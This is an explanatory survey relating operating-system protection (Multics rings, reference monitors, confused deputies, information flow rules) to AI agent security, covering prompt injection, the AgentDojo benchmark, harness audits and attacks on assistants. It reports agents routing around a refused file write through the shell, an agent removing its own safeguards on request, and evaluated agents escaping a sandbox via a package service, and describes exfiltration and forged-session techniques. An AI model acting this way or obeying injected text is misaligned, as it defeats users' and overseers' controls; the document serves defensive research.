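# Operating system privilege rings and information flow control in multi-model AI systems

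## Operating system protection and how an AI agent works

An operating system is the software that shares one computer's memory, storage and devices among many programs. Some programs contain mistakes and some are hostile, so the operating system also has to prevent each one from accessing anything it has no right to use. Much of this protection relies on privilege rings, nested levels of authority at which the processor runs code. Another technique, information flow control, labels data according to how secret they are or how trustworthy their source is, and restricts where the labelled data may go.

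Since 2023, researchers have rebuilt these mechanisms around large language models, programs that only take in and produce text. When ordinary software carries out the actions a model requests, such as sending an email or paying a bill, the model's mistakes have consequences, and text from a stranger can influence what it does. Many systems now divide the work among several models, with one planning and another reading documents, and the models pass free text to each other. Operating system protection developed around fixed formats, such as numbered memory segments and listed entry points, and adapting it to free text is a recurring difficulty in the field.

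### Rings and gates

The idea of rings comes from Multics, a time-sharing system that MIT developed with Honeywell and, until 1969, Bell Telephone Laboratories. Most computers of the period had two modes, one for users and one for the supervisor, the core of the operating system, now usually called the kernel. The Multics designers extended these two modes to a series of rings. Schroeder and Saltzer (1972), in *A Hardware Architecture for Implementing Protection Rings*, described a processor that enforced them. Each running program has rings numbered from 0 upwards (Multics used eight), and each ring's access rights are a subset of those of every lower-numbered ring. Ring 0 therefore has the most authority and ring 7 the least.

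Multics divided memory into segments, and the processor kept a short descriptor for each one. The descriptor held read, write and execute flags and three ring numbers, R1 ≤ R2 ≤ R3. Code in rings 0 to R1 could write to the segment, and code in rings 0 to R2 could read it. Code in rings R1 to R2 could execute it, while code in rings R2 + 1 to R3 could enter it only at approved points. For example, if a data segment has R1 = 1, R2 = 4 and only the execute flag off, the supervisor in rings 0 and 1 can change it, an ordinary program in ring 4 can read but not change it, a program in ring 5 can do neither, and no program can execute it. The processor already had to consult the descriptor to find the segment in physical memory, so the check took little extra time and no program could skip it.

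A program in an outer ring still needs operations that only an inner ring may perform, such as starting a disk transfer. If it could jump to any instruction in the supervisor's code, it could skip a security check by landing just after it. Multics therefore allowed a program to enter an inner, lower-numbered ring only through a gate, a fixed entry point on a list attached to the segment. The processor blocked any other inward transfer and passed control to a fixed location in the supervisor. Moving outwards needed no gate because the program only gave up authority.

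A caller can still misuse a gate through the arguments it passes. These include the addresses of the data it wants processed, and one of them may point to memory the caller could not itself read or write. The privileged code would then read or overwrite that memory on the caller's behalf. The Multics processor dealt with this by attaching a ring number to each address. As it resolved an address, it kept the highest ring number of any code that could have influenced the result, including code that could have written to the memory where the address was stored. It then checked the access as if the program were running in that ring. This is an early example of a label that follows data through a computation, though it applied only to addresses.

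Multics kept its most basic operations (access control, input and output, and the allocation of memory and processor time) in ring 0, and put accounting and file search in ring 1. Rings 2 and 3 were for subsystems that users built themselves, such as a program that gives others access to a sensitive database and logs each request. Ordinary user programs ran in ring 4, and a user could run a borrowed or untested program in ring 5. Code in rings 6 and 7 had no access to the supervisor's gates, so a grading program in ring 4 could use those rings to run the student programs it was marking.

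The x86 processors in most personal computers and servers have four privilege levels, called rings 0 to 3. These restrict access to memory, the ports that lead to devices, and certain machine instructions. About 15 instructions work only in ring 0, according to *CPU Rings, Privilege, and Protection*. The processor keeps the current level in a two-bit field that a program cannot set directly. If a program in ring 3 tries to run a reserved instruction or touch a page of memory reserved for the kernel, the processor raises an exception and hands control to the kernel. To open a file or send a network packet, the program must make a system call, a request that enters the kernel at an address only ring 0 code can set. An administrator's programs also run in ring 3, because the level does not depend on who is logged in.

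Windows and Linux use only levels 0 and 3. The useful memory protection on x86 processors works page by page, and a single flag on each page marks whether it belongs to the kernel, so the middle levels add little. Windows also once ran on some other processors that had only two levels, which was another reason not to depend on four. The computer scientist Maurice Wilkes wrote in 1994 that rings were easy to build in hardware but gave system programmers little or no improvement over two modes. Part of the problem is that rings are ordered, and each protects its contents only against the rings outside it. As Schroeder and Saltzer conceded, this means rings cannot protect two programs in the same process from each other when neither trusts the other.

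Whether a processor has two privilege levels or eight, its hardware prevents code in an outer ring from writing to the kernel's memory, executing reserved instructions or entering the kernel except at fixed points. This holds regardless of what the program contains or what its author intended, because the processor only compares privilege numbers and does not have to interpret anything. The rings do not help if the kernel code at one of those entry points mishandles a request.

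### The reference monitor

The US Air Force recognised the size of that remaining problem around 1970, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and had to assume that one of them might be malicious and able to write programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports a panel's conclusions about what protection would require. They centre on the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by a subject (a user or a program) to an object (a file, a device, another program) against a list of what that subject may do.

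Anderson gave the mechanism three requirements:

- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that an attacker can alter is worthless.
- It must always be invoked. Any program that runs with the check suspended becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the other requirements too.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it meets the first two.

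GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell machines, shows how a real system falls short. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But the program needed the supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the confinement switched off, even when acting for that user. If the supervisor is counted as the reference monitor, then the monitor and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and attackers in several authorised exercises had already broken it.

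The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for the whole system to be secure. On an ordinary computer it includes the processor, the kernel and the access rules. A failure in any of these can break the system's security, so designers try to keep the set small. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities argue that a language model belongs outside the trusted computing base and should be treated like an ordinary user program that might do anything. They say better-behaved models reduce the load on the other defences, but security must not depend on the model's behaviour alone.

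### Least privilege and the confused deputy

A reference monitor enforces the rules its operators give it, even if those rules are bad. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) is the best-known guide to writing good ones. Its principle of least privilege holds that every program and user should have only the rights the job requires. For example, a program that only reads a calendar should not have the right to delete entries, so that a flaw in the program cannot delete any.

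Even a sensible grant of rights can go wrong when one program works for two parties. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the standard case, which happened at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Tymshare's compiler, which translated users' programs into machine code, kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company gave it the right to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output. When one user named the billing file, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the right to write in that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

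No check failed, because it was the compiler that accessed the billing file, and it had the right to do so even though the user did not. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from both the company and the user, with no way to state which it was using for a given file. Security engineers have since used "confused deputy" for any program that a less privileged party induces to misuse its authority. The Multics treatment of arguments solves a form of this problem for memory addresses, but a file name is only a string of characters, with no record of who supplied it.

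Tymshare first gave the compiler a system call for switching between its two authorities, but other programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that each identify a file and grant access to it. A user who wants debugging output in a file must then give the compiler a capability for that file, so a user without a capability for the billing records cannot direct the output there.

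### Rules that users cannot change

Most everyday permissions are discretionary. Saltzer and Schroeder define discretionary controls as those that an object's creator may change. The owner of a document decides who can read it, and programs normally have the same rights as the user who runs them. If the owner runs a malicious program disguised as a useful one, it can therefore copy the document or share it with a stranger. Under mandatory access control, a central authority sets the rules, and neither users nor their programs can relax them, even for data they created.

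Two classical rules for information flow rank programs and data by level. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula's 1973 secrecy rule lets a program read only data at or below its own clearance and write only to places at or above it, so secrets cannot move to a lower level. Kenneth Biba's 1977 integrity rule reverses the directions. It lets a program read only data at least as trustworthy as itself and write only to places no more trustworthy, so less trustworthy data cannot corrupt more trustworthy data.

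Both rules restrict writing according to what a program may have read, and a ring has no equivalent restriction. A ring determines whether code may read a piece of data at the moment of reading. After that, the program has a copy, and if it is allowed to write to a private file and to send messages to a competitor, the ring does not control which of the two receives the copy. Saltzer and Schroeder listed this problem as confinement, which means giving a borrowed program access to data without letting it release the data. A sandbox, a restricted environment in which a program can reach only approved files and services, has the same limit. Information flow control is meant to fill this gap, and it needs labels that travel with the data and rules for combining those labels.

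### The agent loop

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions and reading their results until a task is done. The actions are tool calls, requests to run a named function such as "search the mailbox" or "send an email" with arguments that the model supplies. The model cannot run anything itself. Around it sits the harness, ordinary software that builds the model's input and executes the calls. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe the cycle in a form that covers most current agents:

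1. The harness gives the model the conversation so far, with a description of the available tools.
2. The model produces either a reply to the user or a tool call in a structured format that the harness can parse.
3. If the output is a tool call, the harness runs it (or declines to) and adds the result to the conversation.
4. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final reply.

The model's context is all the text it receives at a given step. The harness stores this text as separate messages, each with a role: system for the developer's standing instructions, user for the person's request, assistant for the model's own output, and tool for tool results. Before each step, the harness joins the messages into one string, where the roles remain only as markers. The model processes the developer's instructions, the user's request and the body of an unknown sender's email in the same way,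 as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text).

In the formal account by Costa and colleagues, a model is a function

M : Msg* × F* → tool call or reply,

where Msg* is a sequence of messages and F* a list of tools. A tool is a function

f : D × str* → D × str,

which takes the state of the outside world (the mailbox, the calendar) and some strings as arguments, and returns a changed state and a string. A tool can thus do two things of interest to an attacker. It changes the world, and it puts a string of unrestricted content into the messages from which the model will choose its next call.

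A tool call resembles a system call because a program that cannot act directly on the outside world requests an action, and other software decides whether to perform it. The resemblance is weaker for inputs. A processor can block execution of a segment whose execute flag is off, even if its contents look like a program, and database software can similarly keep a customer's input from running as a command. A language model's context has no execute flag, so any sentence in it may influence what the model does next. Often it should, as when a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in a setup guide.

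### Prompt injection

An attacker exploits this through prompt injection, placing text in data the agent will read so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. Costa and colleagues give an example that can illustrate nearly every mechanism in the field. A user asks an assistant to summarise recent emails on the progress of Project X and send the summary to the user's manager. One email in the mailbox comes from an attacker and contains an instruction to ignore earlier instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to an address outside the company.

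The assistant first calls the search tool. The harness adds the matching emails, including the hostile one, to the context. At the next step, the model should write the summary and call the sending tool with the manager's address. If the injection works, the model instead calls the same tool with the attacker's address and someone's private email as the text. Both calls are well formed, and the user has the right to make either. A permission system that checks only whether this user's assistant may read the mailbox and send email will allow both calls.

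The assistant is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. It has the right to access the mailbox and the attacker does not, so the attacker needs only to supply a destination. Hardy's compiler received the file name through a separate, known argument, so a programmer could have traced where it came from. The assistant's case is worse in this respect, because it computes the address from the whole context, and the finished tool call doesn't record which sentence prompted it.

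The attacker can also do harm without causing an improper tool call. They might write in the email that Project X is three months late, or ask the model to leave out the delays. The right manager then receives an inaccurate summary. Rules about who may send what to whom would not prevent this, but a rule about the trustworthiness of sources might.

Costa and colleagues assume an attacker who can tamper with the untrusted data that tools fetch and can observe the effects of some tool calls, but who cannot alter the user's request, the developer's instructions or the model. Most work on the subject makes similar assumptions, and they describe a realistic attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks, including one on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Instructions hidden in a code file directed the agent to read secret keys from a settings file and then run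 `ping`, a harmless-looking command that tests a network connection. The name of the machine to contact contained the keys, and looking up that name sent them to the attacker's server. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for `ping`.

### AgentDojo and its fixed attacks

Researchers usually compare defences against prompt injection on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with four simulated environments that contain working tools and invented data. Within each environment, it pairs every user task (something an ordinary user might want, such as paying a bill described in a file) with every injection task (an attacker's goal). It places the attacker's text where an outsider could realistically have put it, such as in the body of an email or on a web page.

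| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs | An attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 | Send a security code to the attacker |
| Slack (workplace chat, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 | Send a colleague a phishing link |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | Transfer as much money as possible |
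| All | 97 | 27 | 629 | |

Each run produces three rates. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks. Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects, and the attack success rate is the share in which the attacker achieves their goal. Fixed code decides each case, mainly by checking the state of the environment afterwards, such as whether the money was transferred or the email was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a second language model as judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

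The original results are for models from 2024. Even without an attack, every model solved less than 66% of the tasks. The most effective attack wording presented the attacker's goal as an important message from the user that had to be dealt with first. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, it succeeded in 47.7% of the pairs of user and attacker tasks when it addressed both the model and the user by name, and about half as often when it named the wrong model. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, apparently because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even when they attempted it.

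One of the defences tested was least privilege. Before reading any untrusted data, the model chose which tools the task needed, and the harness withheld the others. This lowered the attack success rate to 7.5%, mostly because many tasks only require reading, while the attacks require sending or paying. It could not help in the 17% of task and attack pairs where the tools needed for the task were also sufficient for the attack. The Project X request has the same problem, since the assistant must be able to both read and send email.

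Figures from different papers are not always comparable, because the benchmark has grown. *agentdojo inspect*, a US government version, added attacks that steal data in bulk, and the main project later adopted them. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that the benchmark now has over 900 pairs. Most papers still use the version with 97 user tasks.

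A more serious limitation is that the attacks commonly used are a fixed set of templates, written without knowledge of the defence under test. Debenedetti and colleagues tried to avoid this by designing AgentDojo so that others could add attacks, and they warned that it is easy to build a weak defence that stops any particular one. A real attacker can try a wording, see whether it works and revise it. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences that had low attack success rates against the built-in templates let through up to 50.0% of attacks revised in this way. *AutoDojo* (2026) automates the revision, using only whether the last attempt succeeded, and also raised the attack success rate against many defences that had looked strong. Agents resisted best when the user's request specified exactly what to do, and worst when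 it left details to be filled in from text that an attacker could reach.

A failed attack is hard to interpret even when the attacker adapts. *RAISED* (2026), which trains models to resist injections, includes a trial with an automatic attacker that learns from its successes. The attacker never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from, and the paper does not count the result as evidence of robustness. Anderson reached the same view in 1972 about the teams that the military employed to break into its own computers, concluding that when such a team fails, the state of the system's security is still unknown. So it matters why an attack on AgentDojo failed. If the harness refused a tool call under a fixed rule about recipients, rewording the hostile email changes nothing, and the remaining question is whether the rule is right. If the model merely ignored the email, a differently worded one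 may still work.

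## The privilege boundary in current agents

In an ordinary computer, the kernel is the code that the processor runs in ring 0, but an agent has no equivalent marker. Its harness and tools are usually ordinary programs that run in ring 3 with the rights of the person who started them, and the model is often a remote service that returns text. Researchers have therefore assigned the roles of kernel and user program by analogy. They disagree about which role the model has, and the choice affects which component has to withstand an attacker.

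### Four places for the model

The oldest analogy treats the language model as the kernel. In a talk summarised by Willison (2023), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy put the model at the centre of a new style of operating system, connecting tools and a file system. The first plans for AIOS, a project to build an operating system for agents, used the same scheme, with the context as main memory and the tools as peripheral devices. The analogy fits the model's role as coordinator, since the model chooses what happens next, but it is a poor guide to security. Every other protection in an operating system depends on the kernel, whereas a model reads email from strangers and may follow instructions in it. If the model is the kernel, a successful prompt injection compromises the kernel, and no component below it can block the resulting action.

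In later systems, the kernel is ordinary software. In *AIOS* (2024), agents are applications that make system calls to a layer with a scheduler and an access manager, and this layer relies on the host's operating system to reach the hardware. *AgentKernel* (2026) similarly leaves memory and devices to the host's kernel, and adds a second kernel that controls which content may enter the model's context, how stored notes inherit trust and what tools may do on the host. Aura, a phone design covered in *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), gives one system agent the highest privilege and confines a separate agent for each app, but a distinct kernel also decides on permissions there.

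*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats the model and its context as the processor, and everything around them as the operating system. According to *From Demon to OS*, a personal website post by panqiwei, Karpathy had also moved to comparing the model with a processor by March 2026. A processor carries out whatever instructions reach it, so nobody expects it to recognise a malicious program by its content. But the comparison has an important flaw, because a processor enforces rings and a language model has no ring numbers to check. On this view, all the protection has to come from the software around the model.

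*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares the model to an untrusted user, the harness to the kernel and the tools to system calls. An operating system should stay secure even when a user installs malware from a phishing email, so the harness should stay secure even when an attacker controls everything the model outputs. The analogy defines the harness's role but not whose permissions the model should have. A user of a shared computer has an account with its own permissions, but the assistant in the Project X example acts with its user's permissions, which are enough for the attack to succeed.

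*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists the components that have to work correctly, an approach that does not depend on a full set of matching roles. These components are the host's operating system, the sandbox, the security policy, the reference monitor and any software that tracks labels. The model is outside this trusted computing base, along with most tools. The paper also treats the model as a possible attacker of the trusted components, so the harness must handle any tool call safely, just as a kernel must handle any system call from a hostile program.

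Analogies between agents and operating systems tend to hide the difficulty of deciding where to enforce rules. Each layer of an ordinary computer can enforce the rules it has the information for. The kernel controls which files a browser can write, and the browser controls which cookies go to which website. An agent, by contrast, turns a request in English directly into shell commands and web requests, with no layer in between where a rule such as "send the summary only to the manager" would naturally belong.

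### A textbook checklist

Except for the model-as-kernel analogy, these views all assign the kernel's work to the harness. Li and colleagues examined how much of that work current harnesses do. They count an agent as an operating system if it shares the host's resources among several activities, gives programs access to those resources only through a fixed interface, and keeps state that affects later sessions. The command-line programming agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI do all three, while a chatbot does none.

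The researchers took 116 mechanisms in 19 groups from standard operating system textbooks. For each one they looked for a counterpart in the documentation of five agents, in their source code where it was open, and in the research literature. Starting from textbooks meant that they could record protections that agents lack entirely, which a list of known attacks would not reveal. Each mechanism received one of five verdicts:

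| Verdict | Meaning | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | Works essentially as in an operating system | 11 | Reading files |
| Degraded | The function exists, but its protection depends on the model's obedience or on a check that another route avoids | 26 | Limits on where the agent may write |
| Missing | No counterpart found | 65 | A memory limit for each task |
| Mutated | Present, but with different behaviour | 14 | Resuming a session restores its text, not its full state |
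| Novel | No operating system equivalent | 9 | Tokens, a resource that is also money |

Each of the nine novel mechanisms also has another verdict, so the counts add up to more than 116. Of the 11 mechanisms that carried over intact, seven are functions, such as reading files, and four are protections that act at the border between the agent and its host. None of the eight mechanisms for identity and privilege carried over intact. The agent has no identity separate from its user's and no privilege ring. A user's request, a web page and a downloaded skill (a package of instructions, sometimes with code) can all lead to actions with the same authority.

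The title calls this ring 0 as a figure of speech. The processor still runs the agent in ring 3, and the host's kernel still limits it to what its user may do. Within those limits, there is only one privilege level. Li and colleagues attribute the imbalance to history. Operating systems acquired their protections in response to attacks, on the assumption that a running program might be hostile. Agents acquired the matching functions in about three years, while their developers treated the model as a cooperative component.

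The distribution of the 65 missing mechanisms is more informative than the total. All six mechanisms for resource accounting are missing, as are nine of the twelve for files and five of the six for networking. The total does not measure danger, because it includes debuggers and crash reports, which matter less to security than access control. The list also counts some items twice. For example, control groups, the Linux feature that limits a program's use of memory and processor time, appear under both isolation and resource accounting.

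### Thirteen experiments on three agents

Documentation often doesn't show whether a limit is enforced by code or only written in a prompt, so Li and colleagues tested 25 of the mechanisms in thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Each run began in a fresh container (an isolated environment on the host) with no route to the internet. The agents ran headless, receiving the task on the command line with no person present, and all three used the same model, gpt-6.1-sol.

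In some runs, a script issued the tool calls in place of the model, which showed whether the harness would block an action regardless of what a model chose to do. In others, the real model chose the calls, usually with five repetitions. The researchers judged the outcome by inspecting the container because tool output was unreliable. One tool printed "deleted" after the harness had refused the deletion. They tested each permission mode separately: the default, a mode for edits, and a bypass mode that removes most approval checks.

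| Test | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| File tool refuses to write outside the project folder (bypass mode) | No | No | Yes |
| Shell command can make the same write (bypass mode) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Built-in web tool checks for internal addresses | Yes | Has no such tool | Yes |
| Shell command can reach an internal address | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent can change its own settings file | In bypass mode | In bypass mode | In bypass and edits modes |
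| Agent can rewrite its own session record (bypass mode) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Forged session record loads as a user message | 8 of 8 runs | 8 of 8 runs | 8 of 8 runs |
| Sub-agent has the same file access as its parent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A successful write in bypass mode is less alarming than it sounds, because someone who selects that mode has asked for fewer checks. In the default and edits modes, Codex CLI's sandbox and Claude Code's approval prompt held. The Gemini CLI result is more serious. Its file tool rejected the write even in bypass mode, which suggests that the developers meant the limit to apply there. Yet in all five runs with the real model, it wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had rejected the write. No attacker was involved. The check fails Anderson's second requirement, that a reference monitor must always be invoked, because it was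 only in the file tool and the model could use the shell instead.

An agent stores its conversation in a file so that the user can resume it later. The three harnesses check the format of each record in that file but not who wrote it. When the researchers added a correctly formatted false entry and resumed the session, all three harnesses placed it in the model's context as a message from the user. An attacker would need write access to the file, but the tools of Claude Code and Codex CLI already have it in bypass mode. Text from an untrusted source could then re-enter the context as a user message. The Multics processor guarded against a similar trick by taking into account which rings could have written to the memory where an address was stored.

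Claude Code and Codex CLI can also ask a second model to approve actions. Li and colleagues fed these monitors empty, malformed and interrupted replies, and the harness blocked the action every time. But both monitors read the text of the proposed action, which the agent writes, and the researchers did not try to make either monitor approve a harmful action. Each check also used 30,000 to 180,000 input tokens in Claude Code and about 6,000 in Codex CLI.

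Some missing checks caused no damage, because the model behaved sensibly. Most of the file-writing tools would overwrite a change that someone else had made since the agent last read the file. With the real model, this did not happen in any of 99 valid runs, because the model read the file again or added its text to the end of the file. A different model might not do the same.

Of the 25 tested mechanisms, 16 matched the earlier analysis, seven needed a more precise description, and two changed from missing to degraded. Another 84 verdicts rest only on the researchers' reading of documentation and design. Li and colleagues calculate that at least half of the 116 mechanisms would still be missing if those 84 changed at the same rate. The calculation is weak because they chose the 25 mechanisms that were testable and unclear from documentation, rather than a random sample.

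The experiments are also limited to one model and particular product versions, and the headless runs omit the person who would normally answer an approval prompt. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 57%. The paper reports no attack success rates because the experiments tested only whether a boundary exists.

### Four assistants under attack

Pirch and colleagues did run attacks on a different kind of agent. OpenClaw, first released in November 2025, is an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own machine, answers messages, and has access to files, email and calendars. It can extend itself by installing skills written by strangers. The study compares it with three related agents. IronClaw is designed primarily for security and runs many of its tools in small sandboxes. Nanobot has a core loop of under 6,000 lines of code. NemoClaw, from Nvidia, runs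 a complete OpenClaw agent inside a sandbox with its own network filter.

The researchers tried 16 attacks, each through a malicious skill or a person whose messages the agent already accepted. They restored the virtual machine to a clean state before every test and used monitoring inside the host's kernel to detect whether the attack had reached its goal. An attack counted as successful if it worked in any of three attempts. The table shows how many of the attacks that applied to each agent succeeded.

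| Protection under attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over what tools execute | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Isolation between users and between skills | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandboxing | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Network and message filtering | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Protection of logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
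| All | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

One of two design faults common to all four agents is that they put trusted and untrusted data into a single context, where one tool's result can influence the next call. On an ordinary computer, two programs in a chain exchange only what they explicitly pass on, and neither can read the other's memory. Pirch and colleagues found no deliberate attempt to provide similar isolation in the agents. In one test, a user told the agent a secret and a second user then asked for it. All four agents disclosed it.

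The other fault is that the checks on file access run at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming messages. An attacker who gains control of that code can tamper with the checks too. In an extreme case, the researchers, acting as an ordinary contact, asked OpenClaw to replace parts of its own program and remove the security measures. It did so, and ran the altered version after a restart. This arrangement violates Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof.

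These results depend on the model more than the paper's conclusion suggests. The main tests used an open model, qwen3.5-122b-a10b. The results barely changed when the researchers repeated the tests on IronClaw with two Gemini models and GPT-5.5, but on OpenClaw only five of the 16 attacks worked unmodified against GPT-5.5. To save money, the researchers did not adapt the failed attacks to the new models, so the lower figure may partly reflect prompts written for a weaker model. In one IronClaw test, a simple prompt injection overcame a refusal by Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model's refusal can stop an attack that the harness would have allowed.

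### Sandboxes and internal levels

NemoClaw, which runs the whole agent in a sandbox, stopped four of the five attacks on the host's files, settings and credentials, all of which succeeded against OpenClaw alone. It stopped none of the five attacks in which one user or skill interfered with another, because both parties were inside the sandbox and had the same access to whatever it contained.

The same limit applies to the Project X assistant. A sandbox could block access to the user's photographs and most of the internet, but it would have to allow access to the mailbox and the mail server because the task needs both. Inside the sandbox, the user's request and the attacker's email could still produce the same tool calls, and the harness would run them with the same rights. A second privilege level would need a rule that treats the two sources differently, such as one that prevents email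 text from determining the recipient. Li and colleagues therefore don't change their verdicts about the agent's interior when someone adds a sandbox around it.

Sandboxes can also fail to contain the agents inside them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing evaluation broke out of their isolation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could all use a service that supplied software packages. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how they made this service send requests to the internet for them and used its shared storage to communicate between supposedly separate runs. The service was a confused deputy because the designers had restricted the agents' own connections but not what this more privileged program would do at their request.

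*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a harness with levels inside it. The harness separates the tools a model can see from the operations it is authorized to perform, so installing a skill may let the model make new requests but gives it no new rights over existing files or services. An operation runs only if the process has a capability for the resource, any limit set for the current task permits the operation, a fixed rule or a person approves it, and enough of the budget remains. A sub-agent can receive only rights that its parent has.

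In 33 test tasks, Zhang's runtime recorded no unauthorised effects and no wrongful refusals (0 of 119 for each). These were the system's own tests. The trusted computing base is large, since it includes the Python interpreter, the storage system, the host's operating system and any outside services the operator has accepted. The runtime is therefore far from meeting Anderson's third requirement, that the mechanism be small enough to analyse completely.

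### Are there problems with no precedent?

Li and colleagues say that for five problems, no operating system defence transfers to agents, because each defence relies on something agents lack. If they are right, copying older mechanisms will leave gaps however well developers do it. But their own comparison of old and new threats gives reasons to doubt the claim for several of the five problems.

An attacker who makes an agent work endlessly uses computing time and costs the agent's owner money. The usual limits on memory or running time do not count money, but a harness can count tokens and stop at a limit. Zhang's runtime already has budgets that apply to an agent and the sub-agents it starts. Charging for computing is as old as time-sharing, and Tymshare kept billing records for that purpose.

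Agents also lack a trusted clock, which is a known problem with a known remedy. An agent learns the date from text, so a false date might make it accept an expired certificate or release software during a freeze. Li and colleagues planted a false date in a note and found no effect in 30 runs, because the model checked the host's clock. When a tool returned a false time, the agents accepted it in all 15 runs. Ordinary programs are equally exposed if they trust a time server that sends a false time. The host already has a clock that ordinary programs cannot set, and the harness could read it directly and apply any date rules itself.

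An agent that can rewrite its own session record effectively controls its own audit log. On an ordinary computer, the kernel writes the log and prevents other programs from altering it. The same defence is easy to apply to agents if the log belongs to a different account or machine. Li and colleagues propose a log outside the agent to which programs can only add entries. Recording why an agent acted is harder, because a tool call doesn't record which sentence prompted it.

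Agents trust their saved sessions, which creates a weakness similar to that of computers that save their memory to disk before switching off. Anyone who can alter the file can alter what the machine does when it restarts. A cryptographic signature would let the harness detect changes made by anyone without the key, provided the agent's tools cannot reach the key. It would not help if a hostile email had entered the conversation normally, because the harness would sign that text along with the rest. Zhang's system addresses a related danger by comparing a restored session's rights with the current ones, so that restoring an old copy does not bring back permissions revoked since it was saved.

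Error messages come closest to being a new problem. An operating system reports a failure as a number from a fixed list, while a failed tool call often returns a paragraph of text, which an attacker may have written. A harness could replace that text with an error code when a file is missing or a connection fails. But an agent repairing a program needs the details of what went wrong, and those details can include text from a file the attacker wrote.

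## Privilege levels trained into the model

In current harnesses, a user's request and a stranger's email can both lead to tool calls with the same authority. Since 2024, model developers have tried to add the missing privilege levels by training models to rank text by its source. If the training works, the Project X assistant treats the attacker's email as a tool result whose instructions it should not follow, and continues with the summary.

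### The instruction hierarchy

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training privilege levels into the model. They compared the models of the time to a computer that runs every instruction in kernel mode, whoever wrote it. They ranked system messages first, then user messages, then the model's own earlier output, and tool results last. The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that is consistent with the higher-ranked ones. For example, an assistant that a developer has set up to sell cars should answer in Spanish if the user asks. If the user tells it to sell a car for one dollar, it should ignore the instruction, or refuse if it cannot otherwise continue.

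The researchers use two opposite methods to create training examples. In context synthesis, a model writes a compound request, such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish", and splits it into parts. The researchers place the parts at different privilege levels and train the target model to respond as if the whole request had been in the system message. In context ignorance, they add a conflicting instruction at a low level and train the target model to give the answer it would have given if it had not seen that instruction.

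In tasks such as translation, no instruction inside the text is legitimate, so these tasks needed a variant of the training method. The researchers first collected answers using an extra system message telling the model to treat any instructions in the text as data. They discarded answers where the model followed the injected instructions anyway, then trained it on the rest without the extra message. For web browsing, they trained a second model to write injections that confused the first, and inserted these into search results.

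The trained version of GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted attacks up to 63% better than the same model without the hierarchy examples. It resisted kinds of attack left out of its training up to 34% better. Only describing the hierarchy in a system message worked much less well. The trained model also refused more harmless requests that looked like attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected it to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

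### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI has since expanded the ranking into what it calls the chain of command. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, has these levels:

| Level | Where the instructions come from |
|---|---|
| Root | Only the Model Spec itself; nobody can override them |
| System | OpenAI, through the Model Spec or system messages |
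| Developer | The developer of the application |
| User | The person using it |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Model Spec that context can override, such as avoiding swear words |
| No authority | Tool results, the model's own messages, quoted text and images |

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. However, the principle of controlling and reporting the side effects of actions moved from root to user level, so a user can now override it.

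The model is supposed to collect all the instructions in its context and give each the level of the message that contains it. It should then drop any instruction that conflicts with a higher-level one, is replaced by a later message at the same level, or looks like a mistake. It should exclude text with no authority from the start, unless a higher-level instruction delegates authority to that text. For example, a user who asks an agent to follow a setup guide delegates authority to the guide.

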